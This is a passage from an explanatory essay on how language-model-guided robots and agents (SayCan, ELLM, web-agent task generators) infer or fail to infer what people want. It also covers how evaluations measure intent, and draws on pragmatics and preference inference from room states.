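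In this version of SayCan, the model first writes a short explanation of the request, which SayCan adds to the prompt before scoring the skills as usual. The robot chose the lime soda when asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, and the jalapeño chips when asked for spicy ones. Ahn and colleagues present these as a few successful cases and give no success rate, so the examples show that the method can handle such requests but not how reliably.

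The explanation can determine the choice before scoring begins. In an interactive demonstration published by Google Research, the explanation for the workout request already names a water bottle and an apple. At the first step, finding water scores 1.00, finding an apple 0.19, and finding an energy bar 0.00. Once the water has arrived, finding an apple scores 1.00. These scores mostly follow from the explanation the model had just written, rather than from a strong judgement against the energy bar.

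An explanation can also add to the request or narrow it. In another case from the demonstration, a person says they don't like caffeinated soda and asks for something else to drink from the table. The explanation restates this as a request for a drink without caffeine, and the drink selected is water. The person objected only to caffeinated soda, so tea would have been acceptable too. An example in Wei and colleagues' prompt makes a similar addition. The request is for "something that isn't a fruit", which could literally mean a sponge, but the explanation treats it as a request for something to eat, as most people would.

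The written explanation lets a person see and correct the assumption, which would be hidden in the scores in the ordinary version.

### What the raters could and could not detect

SayCan's success rates come from raters who watched the robot or read about its work, not from people who wanted a drink. The raters judged both plans and execution against the written instruction. For execution, they watched the robot and answered whether it had achieved "the task specified by the task string".

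For many instructions this is reasonable. If someone asks the robot to throw away the apple, a stranger can usually tell whether it has done so. By a rough count, only about fifteen of the 101 instructions leave open which object the robot should bring or move. These include requests for a soda, a bag of chips, something to eat and a snack.

The test can't detect a generic default, the choice an agent makes for everyone when nothing about the particular person decides the matter. For example, the kitchen had six obvious snacks for the request "Bring me a snack": an apple, an energy bar and four kinds of chips. If equal numbers of people want each one, a robot that always brings an apple satisfies one person in six. Raters who see only the request would still pass it every time, giving it the same 100% as a robot that brought each person the right snack.

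The raters might even mark down a robot for understanding someone correctly. If a regular visitor says "a soda" but always means sparkling water, a robot that brings sparkling water has done what she wants, but two raters who know only her words could reasonably call it a mistake.

The way Ahn and colleagues collected some of the instructions makes intent even harder to measure. They described an event to online workers, such as a robot moving an apple in front of the worker, and asked what they would have said to request it. Because these workers were given the outcome and supplied only the wording, there was no thirsty or hungry person for the raters to check was satisfied. Other requests came from people in a real office kitchen who knew what the robot could do.

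### Whether newer evaluations ask the requester

In some evaluations from 2025 and 2026, the person giving the instructions answers questions, but often about something other than whether the robot did what they wanted. The studies below vary in their practices and are too few to establish which is most common.

*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tests a planner for service robots on 100 randomly generated commands. A plan succeeds if it is complete and free of faults such as undefined functions or steps in the wrong order. This catches broken plans but can't show whether a plan does what a person wanted, because no person made the requests.

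*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Evaluators at seven universities set up a scene, write an instruction and run two robot policies without knowing which is which. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which they prefer and explain why. The person who wrote the instruction also judges the result, by any standard they like. But evaluators choose tasks to compare policies, and may not care about the result after the trial.

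Other studies involve users but assign them a preference. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve participants typed corrections to a simulated robot until its behaviour matched a preference the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Participants rated the new system highest on all five measures. Their ratings are useful evidence of how easily people can correct the robot, but weaker evidence of whether the robot can discover a preference of their own.

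In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants stated their own preferences about things such as the robot's speed and its distance from people. The study assessed the rules that language models derived from these statements, but the robot never drove according to them. In *SkillComposer* (2026), participants wrote their own prompts and said which of two robot-programming systems they preferred. They were judging the whole experience, so a wrong guess about one request could easily have gone unnoticed in the results. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance* (2026) includes questions put to people before the robot starts, but these are about the robot's ability, such as whether people are confident it will succeed.

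In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025), ten people used spoken instructions to change a robot's plan for wiping a tray. They were assigned the goal of cleaning the whole surface. After each change, they said whether it matched their request. They rated 17 of the 24 changes as satisfying, four as partly satisfying and three as unsatisfactory.

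The experimenter rated the same changes and usually agreed with the user, which suggests that an observer's judgement is often a fair substitute for the user's when the goal is clear. But in one case the experimenter was satisfied because the new plan matched the request, while the user was only partly satisfied. Merlo and colleagues think the user missed two sponge positions that the robot needed to finish cleaning but the request had not mentioned. Raters using SayCan's standard would probably have approved that plan.

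## Goals that a language model suggests during exploration

SayCan starts from a person's request, which may reveal little about what the person wants. An agent trained with ELLM has no request to interpret, so what it practises depends on the goals the language model suggests.

### Why novelty is not enough

Du and colleagues compared ELLM with two methods that reward novelty. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed, random weights. The predictions are poor in situations the agent has rarely encountered, so the error can serve as a reward. Active pre-training rewards the agent for reaching states unlike the others in a sample of its experience.

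Neither measure depends on whether the new situation is useful. This matters in Crafter, where Du and colleagues made useless behaviour easy to find. The original game has a single "do" action that means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. They replaced it with verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent try to drink a furnace. Human players rarely try such things. They expect keys to open doors and ladders to be for climbing, and earlier research found that people explored games much less effectively when objects no longer gave these clues.

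Du and colleagues want suggested goals to be diverse, to agree with common sense, and to fit the agent's situation. Diversity raises the chance that the agent will practise a goal resembling a task someone sets later.

The common-sense requirement is that a goal should be both feasible and something people commonly want. "Chop a tree" ranks above "drink a tree" because only the first is feasible. Walking into lava is also feasible, so the only reason to rank it below drinking water is that hardly any player wants to do it. If a language model never suggests drinking a tree or walking into lava, its list of suggestions doesn't show which goals it left out as impossible and which as unwanted.

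What people commonly want also depends on the setting. Drinking water is useful in Crafter because it keeps the agent's character alive. A kitchen robot doesn't get thirsty, so its useful goals are those that serve somebody else.

### How a suggestion becomes a reward

ELLM repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. A captioner, a program that turns the state of the game into words, lists what the agent can see and what it is carrying. It also mentions problems such as hunger.
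2. The language model receives this description, a list of verbs the agent can use, and the question "What do you do?" It replies with several suggested goals.
3. ELLM removes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, which is one run of the game.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what it has just done, for example "chop tree".
5. ELLM compares this caption with each remaining goal. If the closest match is close enough, the agent earns an exploration reward.
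6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy.

The comparison in step 5 uses a smaller language model that converts each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

similarity = (c · g) / (|c| × |g|)

Here c is the caption's vector, g is the goal's, and |c| and |g| are their lengths. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but this made-up example uses two in each. If the caption is (3, 4) and a goal is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For a goal of (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

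The agent's reward is the highest similarity to any suggested goal, provided that it exceeds a threshold:

reward = highest similarity, if it is above the threshold; otherwise 0

With a threshold of 0.9, the agent in this example would earn 0.96 for achieving the first goal.

Removing achieved goals in step 3 was essential. When Du and colleagues left it out, the agent repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

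The reward also depends on wording, much as SayCan's language score depends on how engineers name the skills. In the main tests, the captions came from the simulator and used the same short phrases as the actions. Du and colleagues also tried a captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. People had described chopping grass by its result, such as collecting a sapling from the ground, so the agent never earned the reward for "chop grass" by chopping grass, although it often earned it by chopping a tree. On average, the system missed 11% of the goals the agent had achieved and rewarded many it had not, especially when two goals shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". The agent still learned fairly well, with some loss of performance.

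None of these steps uses an instruction or any information about a person. The reward depends on the agent's surroundings, what it is carrying, what it has just done and which goals it has already achieved, and on a prompt that stays the same throughout training. Du and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require a particular task, so that the agent would be ready for many tasks.

### What Codex suggested in Crafter

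For Crafter, the suggestions came from Codex, an OpenAI language model. Du and colleagues sorted both the suggested goals and the goals for which the agent earned a reward:

| Kind of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree, place plant | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Doesn't fit the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
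| Not sensible | Mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | Make path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Comparing the last two columns shows which mistakes the game corrected. An agent can't drink water where there is none, so suggestions that didn't fit the situation rarely earned rewards, and impossible ones never did. Suggestions that weren't sensible made up a larger share of the rewards than of the suggestions, because an action counted as successful if the agent attempted it in front of the right object. The agent could earn a reward for trying to mine grass, for example, which is pointless. Practice can correct a language model's errors about feasibility, because the agent fails, but a pointless goal that the agent can carry out keeps earning rewards.

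Even with these errors, the suggestions helped. Crafter has a list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones, and Du and colleagues counted how many the agent unlocked in each episode. ELLM unlocked about six without access to the list, while methods that rewarded only novelty unlocked fewer than three. An "oracle" that rewarded exactly the sensible goals available at each moment unlocked about nine, which indicates how much the agent might gain from better suggestions.

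These figures are averages over five training runs, in a version of the game with weaker enemies and crafting tables that need fewer materials. The methods ranked in the same order without those changes. The result is good evidence that a language model can direct exploration towards useful behaviour, if the game's own list is a fair measure of usefulness. A player who wants to build a garden beside a lake might need abilities that the list leaves out.

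### What people wrote into the prompt

Some of the information about useful goals came from the researchers rather than the language model. The Crafter prompt contains two example situations with seven suggested goals between them: eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. The agent earned rewards for ten different good actions during training, and six of those were in the examples. Codex suggested 15 different good actions, eight of which were not in the prompt.

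Du and colleagues tested how much the examples mattered by writing another prompt with only two example goals and longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals were not sensible. The agent still unlocked about as many achievements as before. They describe the experiment as preliminary. One possible reading is that the agent needs some good suggestions at each point and that many bad ones do little harm.

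The second prompt still contains human guidance: instructions to draw on knowledge of Minecraft, to prioritize goals the agent hasn't yet achieved, and to avoid suggestions that are "not possible or not desirable", such as eating a skeleton. That phrase combines feasibility and usefulness, as the common-sense requirement does. Apart from this one example, the prompt leaves the definition of "desirable" to the model.

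### Learning a particular task afterwards

After this practice, Du and colleagues gave the agents seven particular tasks, each with its own reward. Until then, the agents had received no information about what anyone wanted them to achieve.

Continuing to train the same agent worked badly in Crafter. The agent often unlearned skills it had practised, including how to move around and interact with objects. Du and colleagues suspect that the new rewards were so much rarer that training weakened the old behaviour as if it were a mistake. They had more success with a new agent that learned the task from its reward and used the old agent only as a guide. Learning agents normally take some random actions to explore, and here the old agent chose half of those actions. Practice with ELLM thus made sensible attempts more likely, but the new agent still relied on the task reward to learn which attempts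 were successful.

The variant that did best on average also gave the agent a goal in words alongside its view of the game, a design called goal conditioning. During practice, the language model suggested these goals. During the later tasks, Du and colleagues supplied the sequence of subgoals that each task required, so the variant's advantage combines practice on suggested goals with a plan from people who knew the task. Results varied widely between tasks and between runs. Both this variant and the one without goals in words made some progress on all seven tasks, which none of the other methods did, and the one without goals in words did so without such a plan.

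Two of the tasks require behavior that the agent could not have learned through practice. In one of them, "Deforestation", the agent has to chop four trees in a row. Most agents had learned to chop a tree, but ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode, so chopping the second, third and fourth trees brought no reward. A person who needs a lot of wood wants the agent to repeat the action, which the method discourages. The task tested whether telling the agent its goals could get it to use a skill it already had in a new way.

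In "Plant Row", the agent has to place two plants in a row. The captioner lists the kinds of things in view but not their number or arrangement, so the language model could hardly suggest making a row, and the captions of the agent's actions could never show that it had made one. A kitchen robot with a similar captioner would have the same difficulty with someone who likes the mugs lined up with their handles to the right. It could practise putting mugs on a shelf, but the caption would be the same for her arrangement as for any other.

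Another gap came from the language model itself, Codex, which never suggested making the wood pickaxe that an agent needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently keep an agent from learning an important skill. Mining stone was one of the seven tasks, so the subgoals people supplied for it presumably included making the pickaxe. Even with help from practice, this task was so hard that the agents also received rewards for the steps along the way.

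Du and colleagues propose several remedies, such as adding a reward for novelty, describing past achievements in the prompt, or training the language model on facts about the game. These would make the agent more likely to learn to make a pickaxe, but would give it no information about whether its user wants stone.

ELLM's suggestions were worse with smaller language models. Calling a large one at every step would take about 27 hours for a run of five million steps, so the system stored the answers and reused them, even across runs. Du and colleagues expect the method to help less with goals that are hard to describe in language, such as fine hand movements. They also advise more careful study before anyone uses such suggestions as rewards outside a simulator, because language models can repeat social stereotypes.

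### Suggested places for household objects

The Housekeep experiment is closer to a service that a person might want from a robot. The agent has to find misplaced objects and put them where they belong, without being told where that is. Du and colleagues used four one-room scenes with five misplaced objects each, including a lamp, a golf ball and a mustard bottle. They chose this setting because they expected common-sense goals to be especially helpful in it.

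Here the language model answered prepared yes-or-no questions instead of proposing goals freely. For every object and every possible place, the system prompted the model with a question about whether the object should go there, and it accepted the goal if "yes" was more probable than "no". The prompt again included examples that the researchers had answered: a dirty spoon does not belong on a chair, a mixing bowl may go in the dishwasher, and a clean sock may go in a drawer.

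| Scene | Correct places accepted | Incorrect places rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

Even when a model rejects a high share of incorrect places, most of the placements it suggests can be wrong, because a room has many more wrong places for an object than right ones. For example, if scene 4 had 6 correct pairs of object and place and 100 incorrect ones (these counts are made up), the model would accept about 4 of the correct pairs and 12 of the incorrect ones at the measured rates, so three quarters of its suggestions would be wrong.

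The suggestions still improved exploration. In three of the four scenes, agents trained with ELLM put more objects in the right places than agents trained with the other methods. The difference was greatest in the first two scenes, where the model recognised the largest number of correct places.

Some of the errors in the table may not be errors. The model accepted a vase on the living-room table and rejected a pan in the living-room cabinet. Both answers disagreed with Housekeep's list of correct places, which comes from a survey of where people would put things. Du and colleagues find the model's answers reasonable and think people probably disagree about such cases. For a household that keeps its vase on the living-room table, the model's answer would be the correct one. The experiment can't settle this because the simulated house has no resident whose preferences could be checked.

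When Du and colleagues then trained the agents on the correct placements, ELLM did as well as the other methods or better, but the version that received its goals as text got worse at first. They suggest this happened because the agent had learned the whole list of goals as a single text, so changing any one goal made the whole list unfamiliar. If so, correcting a robot about one vase could temporarily disturb what it had learned about the other objects.

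### Robots and game characters that set their own practice

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 develop the same idea, often with models that can look at the scene directly. The smallest change is to tell the model what the task is. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the language model receives a description of the task as well as the history of states and goals:

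next goal ~ language model(history, task description)

The symbol ~ means that the model's probabilities determine the goal. The description lets the person who sets the task influence exploration from the start, which ELLM does not allow. Whatever the description leaves out limits its usefulness for learning about intent.

The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used Google's Gemini model to set tasks for an agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. The team prompted Gemini for instructions that the agent could probably carry out from its current position. Another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The scores therefore reflect human judgement about how well the agent did a task, but not about whether the task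 was worth doing.

The task setter chose tasks in ASKA, a game the agent had not previously trained on. The SIMA Team told the task setter to concentrate on skills that matter for progress, such as gathering resources, crafting and building, and it could also use the agent's test results to focus on weak skills. After training on its own attempts, the agent was tested with instructions from a person. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. So people decided the purpose of the practice and how to use the result, and the model chose the individual tasks.

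The robot system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* has more freedom. It practises in a simulator before anyone gives it an instruction, and saves successful behaviours as pieces of computer code for later use. A language model proposes a number of tasks, and the system selects the one with the highest product of two scores:

score = novelty × learnability

For each combination of an object and a skill, novelty is 1 / √(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier attempts. A combination the robot has never tried scores 1, and one it has tried three times scores 0.5. Learnability is 4r(1 − r), where r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. Learnability is highest, at 1, when r is 50%, and drops to 0.36 when r is 90%.

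Suppose the robot has never tried to move a bowl, which takes skills that work 90% of the time, and has tried three times to open a drawer, which takes skills that work half the time. The bowl scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 and the drawer scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot practises with the drawer. Like SayCan's score, this one is the product of two factors, but neither factor depends on a request or on how often people want drawers opened. Any preference for useful tasks has to come from the goals the language model proposes.

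The practice helped the robot with tasks it had not seen. The new system averaged 43.8% success on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with objects, compared with 23.2% for an earlier system that also writes code to control a robot. Part of this difference may come from how the new system checks and corrects its code. The earlier system's success in another simulator rose by 8.9 percentage points when the researchers gave it only the saved skills, which is clearer evidence that the practice itself helped. The tasks in both tests came from existing benchmarks.

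Other researchers let a model choose when to practise but give it less control over what to practise. *Tether* (2026) describes a robot that sends a picture of the scene to a vision-language model, which suggests a suitable task. The choice also depends on which tasks the robot can carry out and which kinds of example it still needs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, restrict the choice further. A vision-language model checks which tasks from a fixed list are feasible in the scene left by the previous attempt. The robot then chooses among the feasible tasks, weighting each by its recent failure rate, with a small minimum so that it never drops a task entirely. If it succeeds at one task 40% of the time and another 90% of the time, their weights are 0.6 and 0.1, so it practises the first six times as often when both are feasible.

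On eight real tasks, the success rate as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours and needed a person to restore the scene 30 times. Fang and colleagues fixed the list of tasks in advance so that the robot would stay within what its underlying policy could handle. This also lets people see the whole list and object to anything on it. The robot can get better at the tasks somebody chose, but it will not discover that people want a task that isn't on the list.

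*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in tailoring a model's suggestions to a particular use. It addresses which demonstrations, recorded elsewhere, would most help a robot that will work somewhere data is hard to collect, such as a private home. A vision-language model receives videos and a description of the intended task and proposes what to demonstrate. The system then estimates how much each demonstration reduces the robot's errors on a few examples from its future workplace. People make more demonstrations of the tasks with the highest estimated benefit, and the model receives the ranking when it makes new proposals.

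Dass and colleagues include this check because practising a task that looks relevant may not improve the robot's performance. Practising with a similar mug might teach the robot a movement that fails with the mug in the actual kitchen. They report better results than those of several other methods and experienced roboticists. GUILD can make this check only because somebody has already shown the robot what it will need to do. ELLM makes no such check during practice because it has no intended task to check against.

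### Practice tasks for agents that use a computer

Agents that use websites and other software need practice tasks too, and paying people to write them is expensive. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms that apply equally well to ELLM. During training, the developers don't know the distribution of tasks that real users will ask for (which are common and which are rare), so they substitute tasks that a language model proposes.

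For a popular website, the model may be given only the site's name. For less familiar websites, Zhou and colleagues also tried giving it ten screenshots per site from people's demonstrations. On a group of websites built for testing, practice on goals proposed from names alone raised the success rate from 18.0% to 24.6%. With the screenshots, it rose to 25.7%. The small difference could mean that the model needs little beyond the name, or that it can learn more from ten screenshots about what a site can do than about what its users want.

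The result is more convincing because the test tasks came from benchmarks rather than from the model's own proposals. A version of the agent that did not write out its reasoning also improved on the proposed tasks, but it did significantly worse on the human-written benchmark tasks. Still, the benchmark tasks were not requests from people using the websites for their own purposes. Zhou and colleagues had rewritten 100 of the 208 test tasks on these sites because the originals were too hard for the available open models.

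*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) compares proposals from models and people more directly. Language models proposed tasks for 100 websites, given only each site's address and some examples, and human annotators wrote their own. Other workers then tried to carry out the tasks, and completed 89% of those from the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 54% of those from the annotators. The gap was widest for obscure websites, which the annotators didn't know.

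This comparison measures feasibility. Trabucco and colleagues asked for realistic tasks that a "hypothetical user" might want, but the workers reported only whether they could complete each one. Feasibility is a sensible requirement for practice tasks, since an agent learns little from a task it can't finish, but it could easily mislead as a measure of what people want. Someone may want a pharmacy to deliver this afternoon and ask for that on its website, even if the pharmacy doesn't deliver. In this test, that request would count against whoever wrote it.

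The annotators were also guessing what visitors wanted, because they wrote tasks for a study, and many of them had no reason to visit the sites. A fuller comparison would need a record of what visitors were trying to do, including failed attempts. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Trabucco and colleagues base their comparisons on such a record.

More recent work tries to make the proposals broader. *SynthAgent* (2025) criticises an earlier method for staying on the surface of websites and producing tasks that are often simple and repetitive. *AutoSurfer* (2026) similarly criticises a system that starts from the homepage, because it can miss important tasks that depend on deeper pages. The system in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) explores an application before proposing tasks, and uses pictures of what it found to keep them feasible. The model is prompted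 for every possible task of a given kind. This should cover more of what the software can do, but the resulting list doesn't show which features people use every day and which they never open.

Another approach is to prompt the model to act as a user. The prompt in *AgentSynth* (2025) includes a computer screen, the statement "You are a real user on this computer", and a request for a task that such a user might perform. The task should also be simple, specific and different from the others, which is convenient for training but not always typical of what people ask. *MolmoWeb* (2026) uses a language model to generate some of its practice tasks so that they match the distribution of tasks in a web benchmark. An agent trained this way should do well on that benchmark, and will do well for users to the extent that the benchmark resembles their requests.

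*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) adds invented users. One language model writes personas, each with a background, expertise and goals, and another proposes tasks that suit them, using products and accounts that exist on the site. A persona who runs a small bakery might look for flour in bulk, while one who is furnishing a first flat might compare lamps. This makes the tasks more varied than they would be with a single imagined user, and of these systems, this one comes closest to treating users as individuals. But the baker's goals come from the same kind of model that proposes the task, so they are an unconfirmed guess about what bakers want.

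## Whether knowing what is possible reveals what is wanted

An invented baker's wants are a guess, but an affordance score at least estimates something real about the robot and the room. There is a short argument that knowing what can be done in a kitchen does not help a robot narrow down what the person there wants, but there are also several good objections to it.

### Opposite wants, same score

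Ahn and colleagues describe the affordance score as an estimate of whether the robot will do something if asked. The score depends on the robot's present state and the skill. Suppose one person wants tea and another hates it, and the robot faces the same shelf both times. "Pick up the tea" gets the same score for both people, say 0.4, so the robot can't use the score to tell which of them wants tea.

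Probability notation shows exactly what this argument claims. Let W be what the person wants, S the state, and A the affordance score of one particular skill. Then:

p(A | S, W) = p(A | S)

The left side is the probability of a certain score, given the state and what the person wants. The right side is the probability of that score given the state alone, and the two are equal. Statisticians call this conditional independence and also write it A ⊥ W | S (A is independent of W, given S). It holds here because the scoring formula returns a single number for each state and skill, whoever is asking.

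Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

p(W | A, S) = p(W | S) × p(A | S, W) / p(A | S) = p(W | S)

The fraction equals 1, so the score should not change the robot's estimate of what the person wants. If the robot assigned a 20% probability to the person wanting tea, it should keep that probability whether the score is 0.4 or 0.9.

The argument is sound, but because it conditions on the state, it shows only that the score adds nothing for a robot that already knows the state. It doesn't show that the state is uninformative, and it leaves out the person's instruction, I. When the instruction is included, the same reasoning gives p(W | A, S, I) = p(W | S, I). The state and the instruction together may reveal a good deal about what the person wants, and the state may even change what the instruction means.

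The score can also lose evidence in the state about what the person wants. If she reaches for the tea, her hand in the camera image is a strong sign that she wants it. But her hand may also block the gripper, so the score for picking up the tea could fall just as what she wants becomes obvious.

### People usually ask for what they think is possible

One objection is that requests and abilities are closely linked. The philosopher John Searle set out four conditions for a request, which teaching material from the University of Mosul (2025) lists for the example "Can you pass the salt?":

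- Preparatory condition: the hearer is able to do it.
- Sincerity condition: the speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- Propositional content condition: the speaker is talking about a future act of the hearer.
- Essential condition: the words count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

"Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the first condition, but people understand it as a request. A summary of Searle's paper on indirect speech acts, published by John Benjamins, explains that this works because a speaker making a request must assume that the hearer can comply. A robot that hears a request can therefore infer something about what the speaker believes is possible. If "bring me that" could refer to a can or to the refrigerator behind it, the speaker almost certainly means the can.

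However, Searle lists ability and wanting as separate conditions. Everyone at a dinner table can pass the salt all evening, so their ability to pass it doesn't show when somebody wants it. The hearer learns of the want through the request, and ability only helps the hearer work out what the request means. The link between ability and wanting also depends on the speaker's assumptions, which can be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that the last bottle of water is gone can still want water and ask for it.

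Experiments on how people follow instructions show that listeners quickly use feasibility in this way. In *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension*, Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002) recorded where people looked while they moved objects around a table. In the first experiment, twelve participants heard instructions to put a small object, such as a whistle, either "inside" or "below" a container. The table held four possible destinations, and either one or three of them were containers.

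When participants heard "below", they began to look more at the correct container about 350 to 400 milliseconds after its name began. When they heard "inside" and there was only one container on the table, they began to do so as the word "inside" was ending, before they heard the container's name. They had apparently ruled out the board, the napkin and the rope because nothing can go inside them.

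The second experiment tested whether the size of the objects also mattered. Sixteen other participants picked up an object, such as a cube, and heard "put it inside the can" or "put it inside a can". There were two cans, one large and one small, and the cube fitted either both or only the large one. The table shows when participants first looked reliably more at the can they went on to choose than at the other, measured from the start of the word "can".

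| Instruction | Cube fits only the large can | Cube fits both cans |
|---|---|---|
| "Inside the can" | 300–400 ms | 400–500 ms |
| "Inside a can" | 500–600 ms | 200–300 ms |

After "the can", participants were faster when only one can was big enough for the cube. "The" implies one relevant can, and the size of the cube showed which one it was. After "a can", participants were slower when only one can was big enough, because "a" suggests a choice among several. If they had only looked for somewhere the cube would fit, a single suitable can would have made them faster with either word. Chambers and colleagues conclude that listeners combine feasibility with what the words imply about the speaker's meaning. They also consider a slower process, in which listeners think about size only when "the can" fails to identify one can, but feasibility would still help them interpret the words.

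Feasibility can affect how people understand the grammar of a sentence. *Integration of Social Context vs. Linguistic Reference During Situated Language Processing* describes an earlier experiment with the instruction "Put the apple on the towel in the box". When there was one apple, participants at first took "on the towel" as the place to put it. When there were two, they took it as a description of which apple to move. In 2004, Chambers, Tanenhaus and James Magnuson adapted this design with instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour". One or both of the two eggs were liquid. When only one could be poured, listeners tended to mistake "in the bowl" for the place to pour it, as if it were the only egg.

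In the can experiments, the speaker stood beside the table and the participant had just picked up the cube. Both could see how big everything was, so the participant could assume the speaker knew which can would work. *Who is respectful* summarises other eye-tracking studies in which knowledge and beliefs shared by speaker and listener constrained how the listener understood the words. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2008), in *Real-time investigation of referential domains in unscripted conversation*, found that listeners also narrow down the possible objects from the earliest moments in ordinary conversation, not only when they hear scripted commands.

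A person who calls to a kitchen robot from her desk may not know what is on the counter, and she probably has only a rough idea of what the gripper can hold. If she asks for "the mug" when two are on the counter and the robot can lift only one, she may well mean the one it can't lift.

### Rooms show what people have done in them

Another objection is that people usually put things where they want them, so a robot that studies a room might learn about the people who use it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea.

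In the main example, a person called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to say that the robot shouldn't break it. But the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time. This would be unlikely if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that she does. The robot can infer much less from the carpets, because they would look the same whether she liked them or not.

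The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes Alice's preferences with a set of numbers, θ, which say how much she values features such as unbroken vases or apples in a basket. It then calculates how likely the present state, s₀, would be under each possible θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

Each "past" is a sequence of actions Alice might have taken. The algorithm assumes that she usually chose actions that served her preferences, with some randomness when the options were about equally good. It searches for the θ that best explains the room, taking into account a prior assumption about which preferences are likely.

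Suppose, for illustration, that the vase would survive 95% of the time if Alice cared about it and 50% of the time if she didn't. If the robot first thought she was as likely to care as not, finding the vase intact would raise its estimate that she cares to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. One room had apple trees and a basket holding two apples, and the robot had no specified task. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and began harvesting them. Two comparison methods, designed only to avoid changing things, harvested none. In another room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it used the remaining battery when the train needed power. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since a wish to get rid of them would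 explain the missing one nearly as well.

In one of the failures, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about whether she did, and the robot walked into the vase on the way to its own goal. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point, its calculation included routes on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

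So this kind of inference does depend on feasibility, specifically on what Alice can do. An intact vase is evidence of her wants only if she could easily have broken it. SayCan's affordance score estimates what the robot can do, which may be quite different. A heavy pan that the robot can't lift gets a low score even if Alice takes it down from the shelf every morning.

An affordance score could still correlate with what someone wants. If she drinks tea every day, she may keep it at the front of the shelf, where the gripper can reach it easily, and its score will be high. But she might also hide her favourite tea at the back so that colleagues don't take it, or drink it so often that only a small, hard-to-grasp packet is left. Her liking for the tea would then lower its score. To use the correlation, the robot would need to know how the tea got there. If it knows this, it can reason directly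 from the tea's position, and the score adds nothing.

Inferring what someone wants from a room also has limits. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm hand-written features and full knowledge of how the room worked, and it also needed an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. If the estimate was too short, the robot remained uncertain about what she wanted. If it was too long, the robot could still learn what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do. For example, if the robot assumed Alice had been acting for a hundred moments, finding that she had collected only two apples would suggest that she didn't much care for them.

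*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the first two requirements by training neural networks to extract useful features and infer which earlier actions probably led to a state. Given a single state from an agent performing a skill as well as possible, the algorithm could reproduce the skill in a physics simulator. A real kitchen gives less clear evidence of what a person wants, because several people leave things in it and none of them acts perfectly.

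A robot also learns mostly about lasting preferences from a room. A basket of apples suggests that someone likes having apples, but it can't show that she wants one this afternoon. Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should act on such inferred tasks at all, since it might do one of them instead of the task Alice set. The room is better evidence of what the robot should leave alone while it carries out a request, which is useful because people often don't mention these things.

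### When the water has run out

Another objection is that if some options are impossible, the remaining ones must be more likely. Suppose that when people in an office want a drink, 50% want water, 30% want cola and 20% want tea. The robot finds that there is no water, and a person says "bring me a drink". If the robot removes water and rescales the other two to add up to 100%, it gets 60% for cola and 40% for tea.

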